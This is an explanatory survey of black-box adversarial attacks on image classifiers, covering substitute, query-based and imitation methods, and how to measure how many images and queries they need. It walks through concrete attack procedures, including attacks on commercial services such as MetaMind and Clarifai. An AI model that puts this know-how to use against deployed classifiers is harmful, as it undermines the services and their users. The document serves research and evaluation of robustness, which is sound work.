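# How much training data black-box attacks on image classifiers need: substitute, query-based and imitation attacks compared

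## The three kinds of attack and the resources they use

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. A black-box attack produces adversarial examples without access to the classifier's weights, the numbers set during training that its answers depend on. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) counted 164 such attacks.

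An attacker who doesn't have the classifier's weights needs other resources. Some attackers collect images and train their own model to practise on. Some send the classifier thousands of inputs and work from its answers, and others download a model someone else has trained. Papers often call all of these resources "data", so an attack said to need less data than another may need fewer images without needing fewer queries.

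### Basic terms

The target model is the classifier under attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, start with a clean image that a model classifies correctly and look for a version that looks the same to a person but that the model misclassifies. Citing earlier work, they note that models misclassify these adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise changes the image much more. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain that a network sums contributions from every pixel, so tiny changes to each pixel add up if they all push the total in the same direction. Larger images have more pixels, so the total can change more even though the limit on the change to each pixel stays the same.

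Finding those directions is easy with white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradient, which measures how fast the model's error would rise for a small change in each pixel. With black-box access, the attacker doesn't have the weights and so can't compute the gradient. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reserves "black-box" for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system and calls those who hold data distributed like the target's training data "gray-box", but Suya and colleagues count these attackers as black-box too. Their convention is more useful for comparing data needs, because in much of the literature the attacker has that kind of data.

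An untargeted attack succeeds if the target returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it return a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. The untargeted goal is easier because, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, an attacker could meet it by running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. The success rate is the share of altered images that fool the target, out of those attempted under stated rules.

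A query is one input sent to the target and the answer that comes back. The answer may be a hard label, which is only the predicted class, or scores, which give a probability for each class. Some commercial services return scores for only the few most likely classes. Scores are much more useful to an attacker because they show the effect of a small change to the input, such as the probability of the right class falling from 0.98 to 0.91, while a hard label stays the same until the predicted class changes.

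Every attack also works under a perturbation budget, the largest change it may make to an image, which researchers measure with one of three norms. As Carlini and Wagner define them, L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.25 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 7 and an L∞ of 0.25. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on all three. A budget must therefore state both its norm and its brightness scale, since some papers measure brightness from 0 to 255. An L∞ budget of 16 on that scale is about 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale.

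### White-box methods, and why they matter to black-box attacks

Many black-box attackers run a white-box method on a model they have, then try the resulting images on the target. Five such methods recur in the experiments.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the model's error J for the true class y:

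x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues (also called I-FGSM), repeats that step many times at a smaller size and clips the picture back inside the budget after each step. PGD, or projected gradient descent, is nearly the same procedure started from a random point inside the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test of a model's robustness. MIM, also written MI-FGSM, adds momentum to BIM, so that each step follows a running total of the gradients so far instead of only the latest one. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong class. It doesn't work to a fixed budget, so an experimenter has to check afterwards whether its output stayed within one.

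Transferability, the tendency of an image altered to fool one model to fool another, makes these methods useful against a model whose weights are hidden. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual explanation, that different models learn similar boundaries between classes around a given image. Transfer is far from reliable, though. When Dong and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures to fool Inception v3, BIM succeeded every time, but the same pictures fooled a similar network, Inception v4, only 22.8% of the time. FGSM was much weaker against Inception v3, but its pictures fooled Inception v4 slightly more often, 28.2% of the time, and MIM's did so 48.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues think that BIM fits its changes too closely to one model and that momentum counteracts this.

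Newer measurements follow the same pattern. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a ResNet-50 network to alter 1,000 pictures with an L∞ budget of 16/255. BIM's success rate was 99.6% on that network, 36.5% on VGG-16 (an older design of the same general type) and 7.5% on a vision transformer (a quite different design). MIM raised the last two figures to 57.9% and 14.5%.

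None of these gains requires extra images. Anyone comparing how much data two attacks need should check that both used the same white-box method and similar pairs of models, because changing either can change the success rate by a factor of two or more.

### The datasets

Most of the published measurements use four public datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Training images | Image size | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
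| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 28 × 28, grey | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing | 60,000 | 28 × 28, grey | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of all sorts | about 1.28 million | varies; often resized to 224 × 224 or 299 × 299, colour | 1,000 |

The three small sets each come with another 10,000 test images, and experimenters often give some of these to the attacker as "other" data from the same source. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) deliberately copies MNIST's format and its split into training and test images, so that researchers can swap one for the other without changing their code. ImageNet is much harder. A 224 by 224 image with three colour channels consists of 150,528 numbers, against 784 for an MNIST digit, and the model has to distinguish a thousand classes, many of them dog breeds.

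### One image, three attacks

An attacker starts with a handwritten 7 from MNIST that the target classifies correctly, and tries to make the target classify it as any other digit within a fixed budget.

In a substitute attack, the attacker trains a substitute for the target model before altering the 7. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) described the original method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. The attacker collects a small starting set, for instance ten images of each digit, sends all hundred to the target for labels, and trains a first substitute on them. For each image, the attacker then finds the direction in which the substitute's output for that image's label changes fastest, and adds a copy shifted one step in that direction. This doubles the set. The target labels the new images, the attacker retrains the substitute, and the process repeats. After six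 doublings, the set contains 6,400 images and the attacker has made 6,400 queries. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradient to run FGSM or a related method on the 7, and submits the altered image to the target in the hope that it transfers.

Papernot's attacker sees only hard labels. Two widely read sources get this wrong. Dong and colleagues write that the method requires the target's full prediction confidences, and NIST describes the queries as score-based. The difference matters when comparing attacks, because an attack that needs only labels works against more targets.

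*DaST* (2020) sorts other ways to get a substitute by what the attacker needs. Some need a model that someone else has already trained, and others need a large number of real images for the target to label. The paper's own method needs no real images. This type of attack, called a data-free attack, trains the substitute only on generated images.

A query-based attack skips the training and works on the 7 directly. One example, for targets that return scores, is the Square Attack, which *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker first covers the 7 with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each lighter or darker by the full budget, and queries the target. The attacker then adds a square patch at a random place and queries again, keeping the patch only if it narrows the gap between the score for 7 and the highest score among the other digits. The attacker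 repeats this step until another digit scores higher than 7 or the query limit is reached. The attack needs no image other than the 7, but it has to start over with new stripes and new queries for each further image.

With hard labels, the attacker has no gap to watch. Attacks for that setting usually start from a picture that the target already puts in a wrong class and move it towards the 7, checking by query that the label stays wrong. Suya and colleagues also describe hybrids, in which a substitute supplies a good starting point for a query-based attack, or queries improve a substitute. A fair count of the resources a hybrid uses has to include both the substitute's training data and the queries.

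An imitation attack, like a substitute attack, trains a copy of the target. In *Adversarial Imitation Attack*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) train the copy against a second network, a generator, which adds a disturbance to a real image from the attacker's collection. The target labels the disturbed image, and the attacker adjusts the copy to give the same label, then adjusts the generator so that its next disturbances make the copy and target disagree. These two steps alternate throughout training. A penalty keeps the disturbances small, so that the search stays near real images and needs fewer queries. The attacker then disturbs the 7 as before, using a white-box method on the copy, and submits the result to the target once.

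An imitation attack is a substitute attack that picks its training inputs differently. Papernot and colleagues choose inputs by a fixed rule that depends only on the substitute. Zhou and colleagues train a network to find inputs where the substitute is still wrong, which is a sensible use of queries if the aim is a faithful copy, and they claim that their attack therefore needs less training data. Their terms can mislead, because they contrast "imitation" with "substitute" as if the two were alternatives, and the "substitute" in their main comparison is a network trained on the target's full training set without any queries.

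### Four resources that go by the name of data

It helps to keep four separate accounts for each attack.

The first column is for distinct real images. It counts only distinct images because both training schemes above turn one photograph into many inputs, so 6,400 training pictures may come from a hundred originals. Images that the attacker only wants to alter, like the 7, belong in a separate column because every attack needs them.

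Human labels are a separate expense, because a person has to name the class of each image. An attacker who can query the target can avoid this expense, since every query returns at least a label. For training a copy, the target's labels are arguably better than human ones because they include the target's mistakes. An attacker who cannot query has to pay for labels or find images that already have them.

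Queries may cost money, run into the provider's limits, or attract attention. Query counts usually exclude the final submission of the finished image; Suya and colleagues define query access as what the attacker can send before that submission.

The last resource is the pre-trained model. An attacker who uses one benefits from images that someone else collected and labelled. Suya and colleagues, who classify attacks partly by the quality and quantity of the attacker's data, list an attack that relies only on a pre-trained model as having no data of its own. This correctly describes the attacker's effort, but it leaves out the model's training images, which are nearly all the data it took to fool the target.

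Attacks that succeed equally often can differ widely in the resources they use. Suppose five attackers each want to alter 1,000 pictures of clothing so that an online classifier gets them wrong, and all five reach the same success rate.

| Approach | Real images for training | Human labels | Queries | Pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download a clothing classifier that others trained on 60,000 labelled images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
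| Train a substitute on photographs that hired people labelled | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Train a substitute from a small set, with six doublings | 100 | 0 | 6,400 | 0 |
| Imitation attack, 1,000 disturbed versions of each image | 200 | 0 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Query-based attack, 500 queries per picture | 0 | 0 | 500,000 | 0 |

The imitation attacker used 25 times fewer images than the attacker who hired people to label photographs, but sent 200,000 queries where the other sent none. If "data" means images in hand, the first and last rows both count as zero, although one relies on 60,000 labelled pictures and the other on half a million queries.

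The order also depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to alter. For ten pictures instead of 1,000, the query-based attack needs 5,000 queries, fewer than the 6,400 of the small-set substitute, and no other row changes. If the service limits each account to 1,000 queries a day, altering 1,000 pictures from one account takes 500 days with the query-based attack but no more than a week with the small-set substitute.

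## How to set up a measurement of data needs

The number of images an attack needs depends on how often it has to succeed. An attacker who is content to fool the target on 60% of pictures may get by with a small fraction of the images that 90% would take. Both numbers may fall if the attacker can send more queries or make larger changes to each picture. To measure a data requirement, an experimenter fixes these conditions and varies only the number of images. The requirement is the smallest number N at which the expected success rate reaches a chosen level s:

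N(s) = min { N : E[success rate with N images] ≥ s }

E is an average over the sets of N images that the attacker might have collected and over the random choices in training. N is the number of distinct real images, excluding altered copies and generated inputs. Five conditions stay the same while N grows: the target model, the perturbation budget, the query allowance, the feedback (hard labels or scores) and the goal (untargeted or targeted).

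Changing the target can reverse a finding about an attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) compares ordinary substitutes with robust ones, which resist adversarial examples better. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the BASES attack succeeded 81.08% of the time with ordinary substitutes and 17.94% with robust ones. Against a highly robust Swin-L network, it succeeded 1.26% of the time with ordinary substitutes and 12.55% with robust ones. The target and the type of substitute therefore both have to stay the same while the number of images changes, or a gain from a better-matched substitute will look like a gain from more images.

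The budget should be small enough that the attack's success rate can still rise with more data. If an attack already scores 99% with the smallest set of images, the experiment can only give an upper limit on N(s). Suya and colleagues found that almost all attacks on standard models reach nearly 100% with a generous budget, but some fall below 60% when it is halved to 8/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses a small budget for its main tests and reports that a more permissive set-up can overestimate how well attacks transfer.

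More images can also make an attack worse. *Spanning Attack* (2020) describes a query-based attack that uses unlabelled images to limit the directions it searches. Results improved as the set grew from 100 to 1,000 images, but according to the paper, they should peak and then decline as the set grows further, because a large enough set would no longer narrow the search. For an attack like this, the experimenter should report the range of N over which success stays above s.

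### What the attacker knows

The first step is to write down what the attacker has. Suya and colleagues classify attacks along four axes:

- **Query access:** whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the finished image.
- **Feedback:** hard labels, scores for the few most likely classes, or scores for all classes.
- **Data quality:** whether the attacker's images have no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the target's training data. The overlap is between distributions, and it concerns both the pictures and their labels.
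- **Data quantity:** whether the attacker has enough images to train a model that helps the attack.

They record separately whether the attacker has a pre-trained model. Sorting 164 attacks this way leaves half of their 24 categories empty:

| Overlap | Quantity | No queries | Hard label | Top few scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Insufficient | studied | studied | one attack | studied |
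| None | Sufficient | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Partial | Insufficient | studied | empty | empty | studied |
| Partial | Sufficient | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Complete | Insufficient | studied | studied | empty | studied |
| Complete | Sufficient | studied | studied | empty | studied |

Eight categories cover attackers who have plenty of images that don't fully match the target's, and all eight are empty. Suya and colleagues consider this situation perhaps the most realistic, since anyone can collect many roughly similar images from the internet, but few people can sample from a company's private training data.

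Two of the axes are too coarse for a measurement. "Complete overlap", for example, covers two different experiments, one in which the attacker has the target's own training images and one in which the attacker has new images from the same source. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the target's training set, whereas Zhou and colleagues used images the target had never trained on.

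The quantity axis has only two values, and it defines "sufficient" by whether the images are useful, which is what the experiment is meant to measure. Suya and colleagues suggest a threshold based on how close the substitute's accuracy comes to the target's. This threshold is easy to check, but a substitute can classify clean images well and still produce adversarial examples that don't transfer to the target.

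The attacker's knowledge of the classes also matters. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, point out that most published transfer attacks use substitutes that share both training data and class labels with the target. To avoid this, they collected about two million pictures from the web and trained their own substitutes on some of them. Their attack lowered the accuracy of ImageNet models by 53.89% with three substitutes trained on 24 classes, and by 57.80% with the same three designs pre-trained on ImageNet. Adding a fourth network widened the gap, with drops of 58.11% and 71.93% respectively.

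Jalwana and colleagues plausibly conclude that prior knowledge inflates transfer results, but their comparison also changes the amount of data. They trained on about 1,000 pictures per class, about 24,000 in total, while the ImageNet models had about 1.28 million. The same problem affects their finding that more classes help. Going from 14 classes to 24 raised the drop from 40.33% to 53.89% with the same three designs, but it also added about 10,000 training pictures. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to keep the total number of pictures constant while changing the number of classes.

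### Has anyone varied the amount?

Suya and colleagues write that studies of how the amount of data affects attacks are "currently lacking in the literature". They recommend testing attacks designed for scarce data with plentiful data, and vice versa.

At least three papers from 2020 varied the amount of data available to the attacker. *Beware the Black-Box* did so for substitute attacks and *Spanning Attack* for a query-based one. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) studied the effect of training-set size for an attacker who has at most a few tens of images and can't send queries. But these papers used different targets, budgets and ranges of data size, so their results can't be put on one graph.

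Work from 2025 and 2026 fills some of the empty categories. Jalwana and colleagues use plentiful web pictures that partly overlap with ImageNet. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) improves query-based attacks with auxiliary images that share neither the distribution nor the labels of the target's training data. Liu, Shi and colleagues use these images and a reference model to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, and then search only among the changes the autoencoder can represent. They report that this still works when the images and the reference model differ substantially from the target and its data.

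Few studies plot attack success against N. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), one of the more carefully designed recent studies, uses 36 network architectures, each trained in two ways, and selects eight substitutes and sixteen targets. It separates the effects of architecture, training method and model size, but doesn't vary the amount of data. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) restricts the attacker to a third of the training data and finds that the attack weakens less than one might expect. However, the model in that test uses 11 measured features instead of images, and a single reduced size isn't enough to find where success starts to fall steeply.

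### Dividing the images

In the cleanest design for in-domain images, the target's training set, the attacker's pool and the test set have no images in common. If the attacker's pool contains the target's training images, the experiment measures the value of leaked data. If it contains the test images, the substitute may have been fitted to the same images that the attack will alter.

Zhou and colleagues kept the sets apart by reserving the standard training set for the target and splitting the 10,000 test images into 9,500 for the attacker and 500 for evaluation. This lets an experimenter use an existing target, but N can't go above 9,500, and 500 test images give only a rough estimate. An experimenter who also trains the target can divide the images differently, for example by giving 30,000 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images to the target, 25,000 to the attacker and 5,000 to evaluation. The target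 then has less training data than usual, which may make it easier or harder to fool. *Privacy Evaluation Benchmarks for NLP Models* (2024), which covers privacy attacks on text classifiers, uses four equal parts, so that target and attacker each have their own training and test data.

Some attacks can't use separate sets of images for training the substitute and for testing the attack. Li and colleagues train a new substitute for each image they alter, using at most 20 images, including the one being altered. Their N is therefore the number of training images per altered image. Another attack might train one substitute on 20 images and use it to alter thousands, so a report should give both the number per altered image and the total.

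### Growing the training set

The experimenter next shuffles the attacker's pool and takes the first 100 images, then the first 200, 400, 800 and so on, with equal numbers from each class. Because each set contains the previous one, a change in success between two sizes comes from the added images rather than from a new random draw. Any images the attacker uses to decide when to stop training also count toward N. For example, Jalwana and colleagues used about 100 images per class for this purpose, in addition to the 1,000 for training.

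Queries tend to grow along with the images unless the experimenter prevents it. In the doubling method of Papernot and colleagues, N starting images and k doublings use N × 2^k queries. With six doublings throughout, going from 100 starting images to 1,600 would raise the queries from 6,400 to 102,400, and any gain might come from the queries alone. Reducing the number of doublings keeps the total constant:

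| Starting images | Doublings | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 6,400 |
| 400 | 4 | 6,400 |
| 1,600 | 2 | 6,400 |
| 6,400 | 0 | 6,400 |

The imitation attack of Zhou and colleagues sends an average of 1,800 queries per training image, so halving the number of images also halves the total number of queries. To keep the total constant, the experimenter would have to allow 3,600 queries per image for the smaller set.

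The whole series then has to be repeated with a new shuffle and new starting weights, because one set of 100 pictures may be much more useful than another. Suppose five repetitions at some N give success rates with a standard deviation of 4 points. The 95% confidence interval for their average is about ±5 points, and twenty repetitions would narrow it to about ±1.9. More test images won't narrow it much if most of the variation comes from the training sets.

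### Calculating the success rate

Zhou and colleagues define the success rate as n/m, where m is the number of adversarial examples and n is the number that fool the target. For untargeted attacks, they alter only images that the target classifies correctly. For targeted attacks, they leave out only images that the target already assigns to the chosen class, so they keep images that it misclassifies as another class. *XSub* (2024) explains that excluding misclassified images keeps the target's own mistakes from counting as successes for the attack.

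Papers calculate an attack's success rate differently, which can change the result by several percentage points. Suppose an experimenter alters 1,000 test images, of which the target originally classified 900 correctly. The target misclassifies 720 of those 900 after the alteration, and still misclassifies the 100 it got wrong originally. Of the 900 altered images, 800 fool the substitute, and 700 of those also fool the target. Of the 720 successes, 60 exceed the perturbation budget.

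| What counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled images, out of those first classified correctly | 720 / 900 | 80% |
| All misclassified images, out of all images | 820 / 1,000 | 82% |
| Newly misclassified images, out of all images | 720 / 1,000 | 72% |
| Fooled images, out of those that also fooled the substitute | 700 / 800 | 87.5% |
| Fooled images within the budget, out of those first classified correctly | 660 / 900 | 73.3% |

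Some papers report the target's accuracy instead. Li and colleagues give the target's accuracy on the altered images, which would be 18% here, and Jalwana and colleagues give the drop in accuracy, which would be 72 points. Readers can convert these figures only if they also know the accuracy on clean images.

The difference grows as the target gets less accurate. If the target classifies only 600 of 1,000 clean images correctly, an attack that leaves every image unchanged scores 0% by the first row's count and 40% by the second's. For untargeted attacks, it is safest to use only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, count any that exceed the budget as failures, and keep the same test images for every N.

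### Sampling error

A success rate p measured on m test images has a 95% margin of error of about

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / m)

Zhou and colleagues report a best untargeted result of 97.06% for their attack on CIFAR-10, from a test set of 500 images. For 97% on 500 images, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 500) = 0.015, or plus or minus 1.5 points. The true margin is probably a little wider. A percentage of exactly 500 images would be a multiple of 0.2%, which 97.06% isn't, so either m was smaller because some images were left out, or the figure is an average of several runs.

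| Success rate | 500 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | ±1.5 | ±1.1 | ±0.5 |
| 80% | ±3.5 | ±2.5 | ±1.1 |
| 50% | ±4.4 | ±3.1 | ±1.4 |

The difference between two attacks' success rates is subject to sampling error from both. If one attack succeeds on 97% of 500 images and another on 95% of a different 500, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so it may be due to chance. Testing both attacks on the same images and counting those on which only one succeeds usually gives a more precise comparison.

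The formula fails when an attack fools the target on all 500 images, because it then gives a margin of zero. A common rule of thumb for that case is that the true failure rate could be as high as 3/m, which is 0.6% for m = 500.

### Reading the requirement from the curve

With the averages plotted against N, the requirement is the point where the curve crosses s. Suppose an experiment gives these results:

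| Images | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 62% | 71% | 80% | 86% | 89% |

If s is 85%, the curve crosses it between 400 and 800 images. Each size is double the last, so it makes sense to interpolate on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 710 images. If the whole curve could be 1.5 points too high or too low, the crossing could lie between about 600 and 900.

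For a target of 88%, the same calculation gives about 1,270 images, but with far greater uncertainty. The lower end is again about 900, but the upper end lies outside the experiment, because if the curve is 1.5 points too high, even 1,600 images fall short. Where a curve flattens, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in N. Publishing the whole curve is therefore better than publishing one requirement near its top, and a one-point difference at 97% is weak evidence that one attack needs half as much data as another.

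### When published rates can be compared

Most readers have to rely on success rates from papers that used different rules. Mahmood and Rathbun offer a quick way to spot a mismatch by describing each paper's definition of success with three numbers, [w_c, w_q, w_ε], each 1 if the paper imposes a condition and 0 if it doesn't. The conditions are that the target returns a wrong class (w_c), the attack stays within a fixed number of queries (w_q), and the altered image stays within a perturbation budget (w_ε). A paper can have a 0 for w_c if it reports only the typical size of the change after a given number of queries, not how many images fooled the target.

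Their example is a pair of query-based attacks on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet. The Square Attack has a success rate of 92.2%, and ZO-ADMM has 100% (98% in their table of results). These rates don't show which attack would do better under the same limit on changes to the image. ZO-ADMM's definition is [1, 0, 0], so a successful attack may change the image by any amount. The Square Attack's is [1, 0, 1], with an L2 limit of 5.

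Mahmood and Rathbun classify 20 attacks. Nine are [1, 0, 1], six are [1, 0, 0], and only two, QEBA and SurFree, impose all three conditions.

Two papers with the same three numbers may still use different test conditions. P-RGF, another query-based attack, has the same numbers as the Square Attack, [1, 0, 1], and succeeds 98.1% of the time on Inception v3. But its L2 limit is about 16.4, more than three times the Square Attack's. Success also depends on the target. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, the PPBA attack succeeds 96.6% of the time on ResNet-50 and 67.9% on Inception v3. A fair comparison therefore needs the same target, norm, budget, query limit, goal and feedback.

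The framework also has no entry for data. It gives [1, 0, 1] both to DaST, which uses no real images, and to an extension of Papernot's attack that uses up to 100% of the target's training set. Mahmood and Rathbun acknowledge in their discussion that such differences make transfer attacks hard to compare. Measuring data requirements needs a fourth condition, that the attacker used no more than a stated number of images from a stated source.

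The comparison should also account for the pre-trained models each attack uses. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same pre-trained models as a newer attack that had outperformed it, and the Square Attack then needed fewer queries than the newer one.

### Iterations and running time

Attackers also use computing time on their own machines. Researchers often try to equalise it by giving each white-box method the same number of iterations, usually 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues object that an iteration can take much longer in one method than in another, and that a real attacker would keep iterating for as long as it helped.

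One test compared MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM, both refinements of BIM, in targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201 network. After 100 iterations each, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse. But it is nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% as it ran longer, and it reached that level before the slower Admix-FGSM could finish 40 iterations.

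Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off, and equalising the attacks by running time. But an attacker without queries can't see the success rate on the target. Success on the substitute is a poor guide, since it reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still climbing. With a robust target, success on the target peaked after about ten iterations, although the substitute's error kept rising until the end of the run. An experimenter should therefore choose a stopping rule that the attacker could follow, and apply it at every N.

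Running time depends on the hardware, so it's only comparable on the same machine. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports time and memory alongside success rates. In one test, an attack using four substitutes together averaged a 45.2% success rate in 5.4 minutes with 18.4 gigabytes of memory, and a more selective version reached the same average in 4.6 minutes with 13.3 gigabytes.

The time spent training each substitute can distort a measurement of data needs. If every substitute trains for 100 passes through its data, one with 10,000 images gets a hundred times as many updates as one with 100 images, and may do better partly for that reason. It is fairer to train each substitute until its accuracy on held-out images stops improving.

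An attack can also need fewer images because it uses more computation. Li and colleagues ran their white-box stage for 300 iterations, the same as for the pre-trained models they compared it with. But they also trained a new substitute for each image, for up to 15,000 iterations. For their 5,000 ImageNet images, that is up to 75 million training iterations, which the figure of 300 does not include.

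## How many in-domain images a substitute attack needs

Published substitute attacks have worked with anywhere from two to 60,000 in-domain images. An attacker with very few images has to compensate, usually with queries, computing time or a large perturbation budget.

### Twenty images and no queries

The attack that Li and colleagues published in 2020 uses the smallest image sets. They call it a no-box attack because the attacker can't query the target and has neither its training set nor a model pre-trained on that set. The attacker has at most 20 labelled images from two classes.

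An ordinary classifier learns little from so few images. Li and colleagues trained two networks, VGG and ResNet, to tell the two classes apart. Both quickly fitted their training images but classified only 68.49% and 63.65% of new images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The usual remedies for overfitting, such as training on varied copies of each image, helped only a little. Adversarial examples made on these networks barely transferred, and eight ImageNet models still classified 81.29% of them correctly on average.

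Li and colleagues turned instead to autoencoders, which compress an image and then build a new image from the compressed version. These overfit less on small sets. But a plain autoencoder only reproduces its input, so it has no reason to learn what distinguishes one class from another. They therefore tried three harder tasks:

- Rotation: turn each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and train the network to return it upright.
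- Jigsaw: cut each image into four tiles, shuffle them, and train the network to restore the original.
- Prototypes: choose one image from each class as its prototype, and train the network to return that prototype for every image of the class.

The prototype task is the only one that uses the labels. If p₀ and p₁ are the two prototypes, the network G minimises the average over the training images of

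‖G(x) − p_y‖²

where y is the label of image x, either 0 or 1. To do this well, the network has to recognise the class. The attacker then alters the picture so that the network's output moves away from the right prototype and towards the wrong one. A network can also have several decoders, each with its own pair of prototypes.

Li and colleagues altered 5,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives averages over the eight targets.

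| Substitute | Training images | Target accuracy | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.29% | 18.71% |
| Plain autoencoder | 20 | 57.78% | 42.22% |
| Jigsaw | 20 | 46.04% | 53.96% |
| Rotation | 20 | 45.35% | 54.65% |
| Prototypes, one decoder | 20 | 33.94% | 66.06% |
| Prototypes, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.26% | 68.74% |
| Pre-trained ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.26% | 63.74% |

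The training task matters a great deal at this size, since the same 20 images gave results from 19% to 69%. Whether 20 images can replace 1.2 million is less clear, because the attacks being compared used different methods. The attack on the autoencoders ended with 100 iterations of ILA, a refinement that strengthens the changes an image causes in a network's middle layers. The attack on the pre-trained ResNet-50 used 300 iterations of plain BIM, which transfers poorly, and the ResNet-50 would probably have come out ahead with a better method.

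A test on a commercial service also suggests that the larger training set has an advantage, at least with a smaller perturbation budget. Clarifai's celebrity recognition system identified all the unaltered test faces correctly. With a budget of 0.1, the no-box attack, using ten face images per substitute, cut the system's accuracy to 15.40%, while an attack using a face model pre-trained on millions of images cut it to 14.29%. With a budget of 0.08, the figures were 33.67% and 21.85%, so the gap grew from about 1 percentage point to 12.

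Li and colleagues also varied the number of images and found, as they expected, that the prototype attack was stronger with more of them. It still worked reasonably well with ten or even two. All of these counts are per altered picture.

### A hundred images and thousands of queries

An attacker who can query the target can start with a small set and end with thousands of labelled inputs. Papernot and colleagues do this with their doubling method, which they call Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. In each round, the attacker retrains the substitute from scratch on the current set S_k, then adds the shifted copies to make the next set:

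S_{k+1} = S_k ∪ { x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x)) : x ∈ S_k }

Here y is the target's label for x, F_y is the substitute's output for that class, and ∇F_y(x) gives the rate at which that output changes with each pixel. The Jacobian in the procedure's name is the table of these rates for all classes. The step size λ is usually 0.1, so each pixel gets lighter or darker by a tenth of the brightness range.

The reasoning is that the substitute most needs the target's labels in the directions where its own output changes fastest. Papernot and colleagues also tried using random noise to pick query inputs, but the substitutes failed to learn from them, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target normally receives.

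Only the new half of the set needs labels in each round, so six rounds from 100 images cost 6,400 queries in total.

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on its users' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images, and 36 hours later the service had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, whose design and weights they couldn't see. They then attacked it from two starting sets, one of 150 images from the MNIST test set and one of 100 digits they wrote on a laptop trackpad. The table shows how accurate each substitute was on unused MNIST images as the number of queries grew.

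| Round | Queries, from 150 MNIST images | Accuracy | Queries, from 100 handwritten digits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 1 | 300 | 41.37% | 200 | 19.89% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 74.86% | 800 | 36.87% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.18% | 3,200 | 56.95% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

Neither substitute was a good digit classifier by the usual standards, but both produced images that fooled MetaMind. Papernot and colleagues used each substitute to alter the 10,000 MNIST test images with FGSM and a budget of 0.3. MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second. Excluding digits that MetaMind would have misclassified anyway would lower these rates by only about a percentage point.

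The two substitutes were 14 points apart in accuracy but less than 6 points apart in success. Success also varied less than accuracy in a test with traffic signs. The target was a network that Papernot and colleagues had trained on 35,000 images of 43 kinds of German road sign. They gave two substitutes 1,000 starting images each and a third one 500. The substitutes with 1,000 images reached 71.42% accuracy, and the one with 500 reached 60.12%. At a budget of 0.3, success ranged from 64.24% to 69.03%, and the substitute with 500 images did as well as the others or better. It had the same layers as one of the substitutes with 1,000 images, so comparing those two is close to a controlled comparison, although each was run only once. Six rounds take 32,000 queries when starting from 500 images and 64,000 when starting from 1,000.

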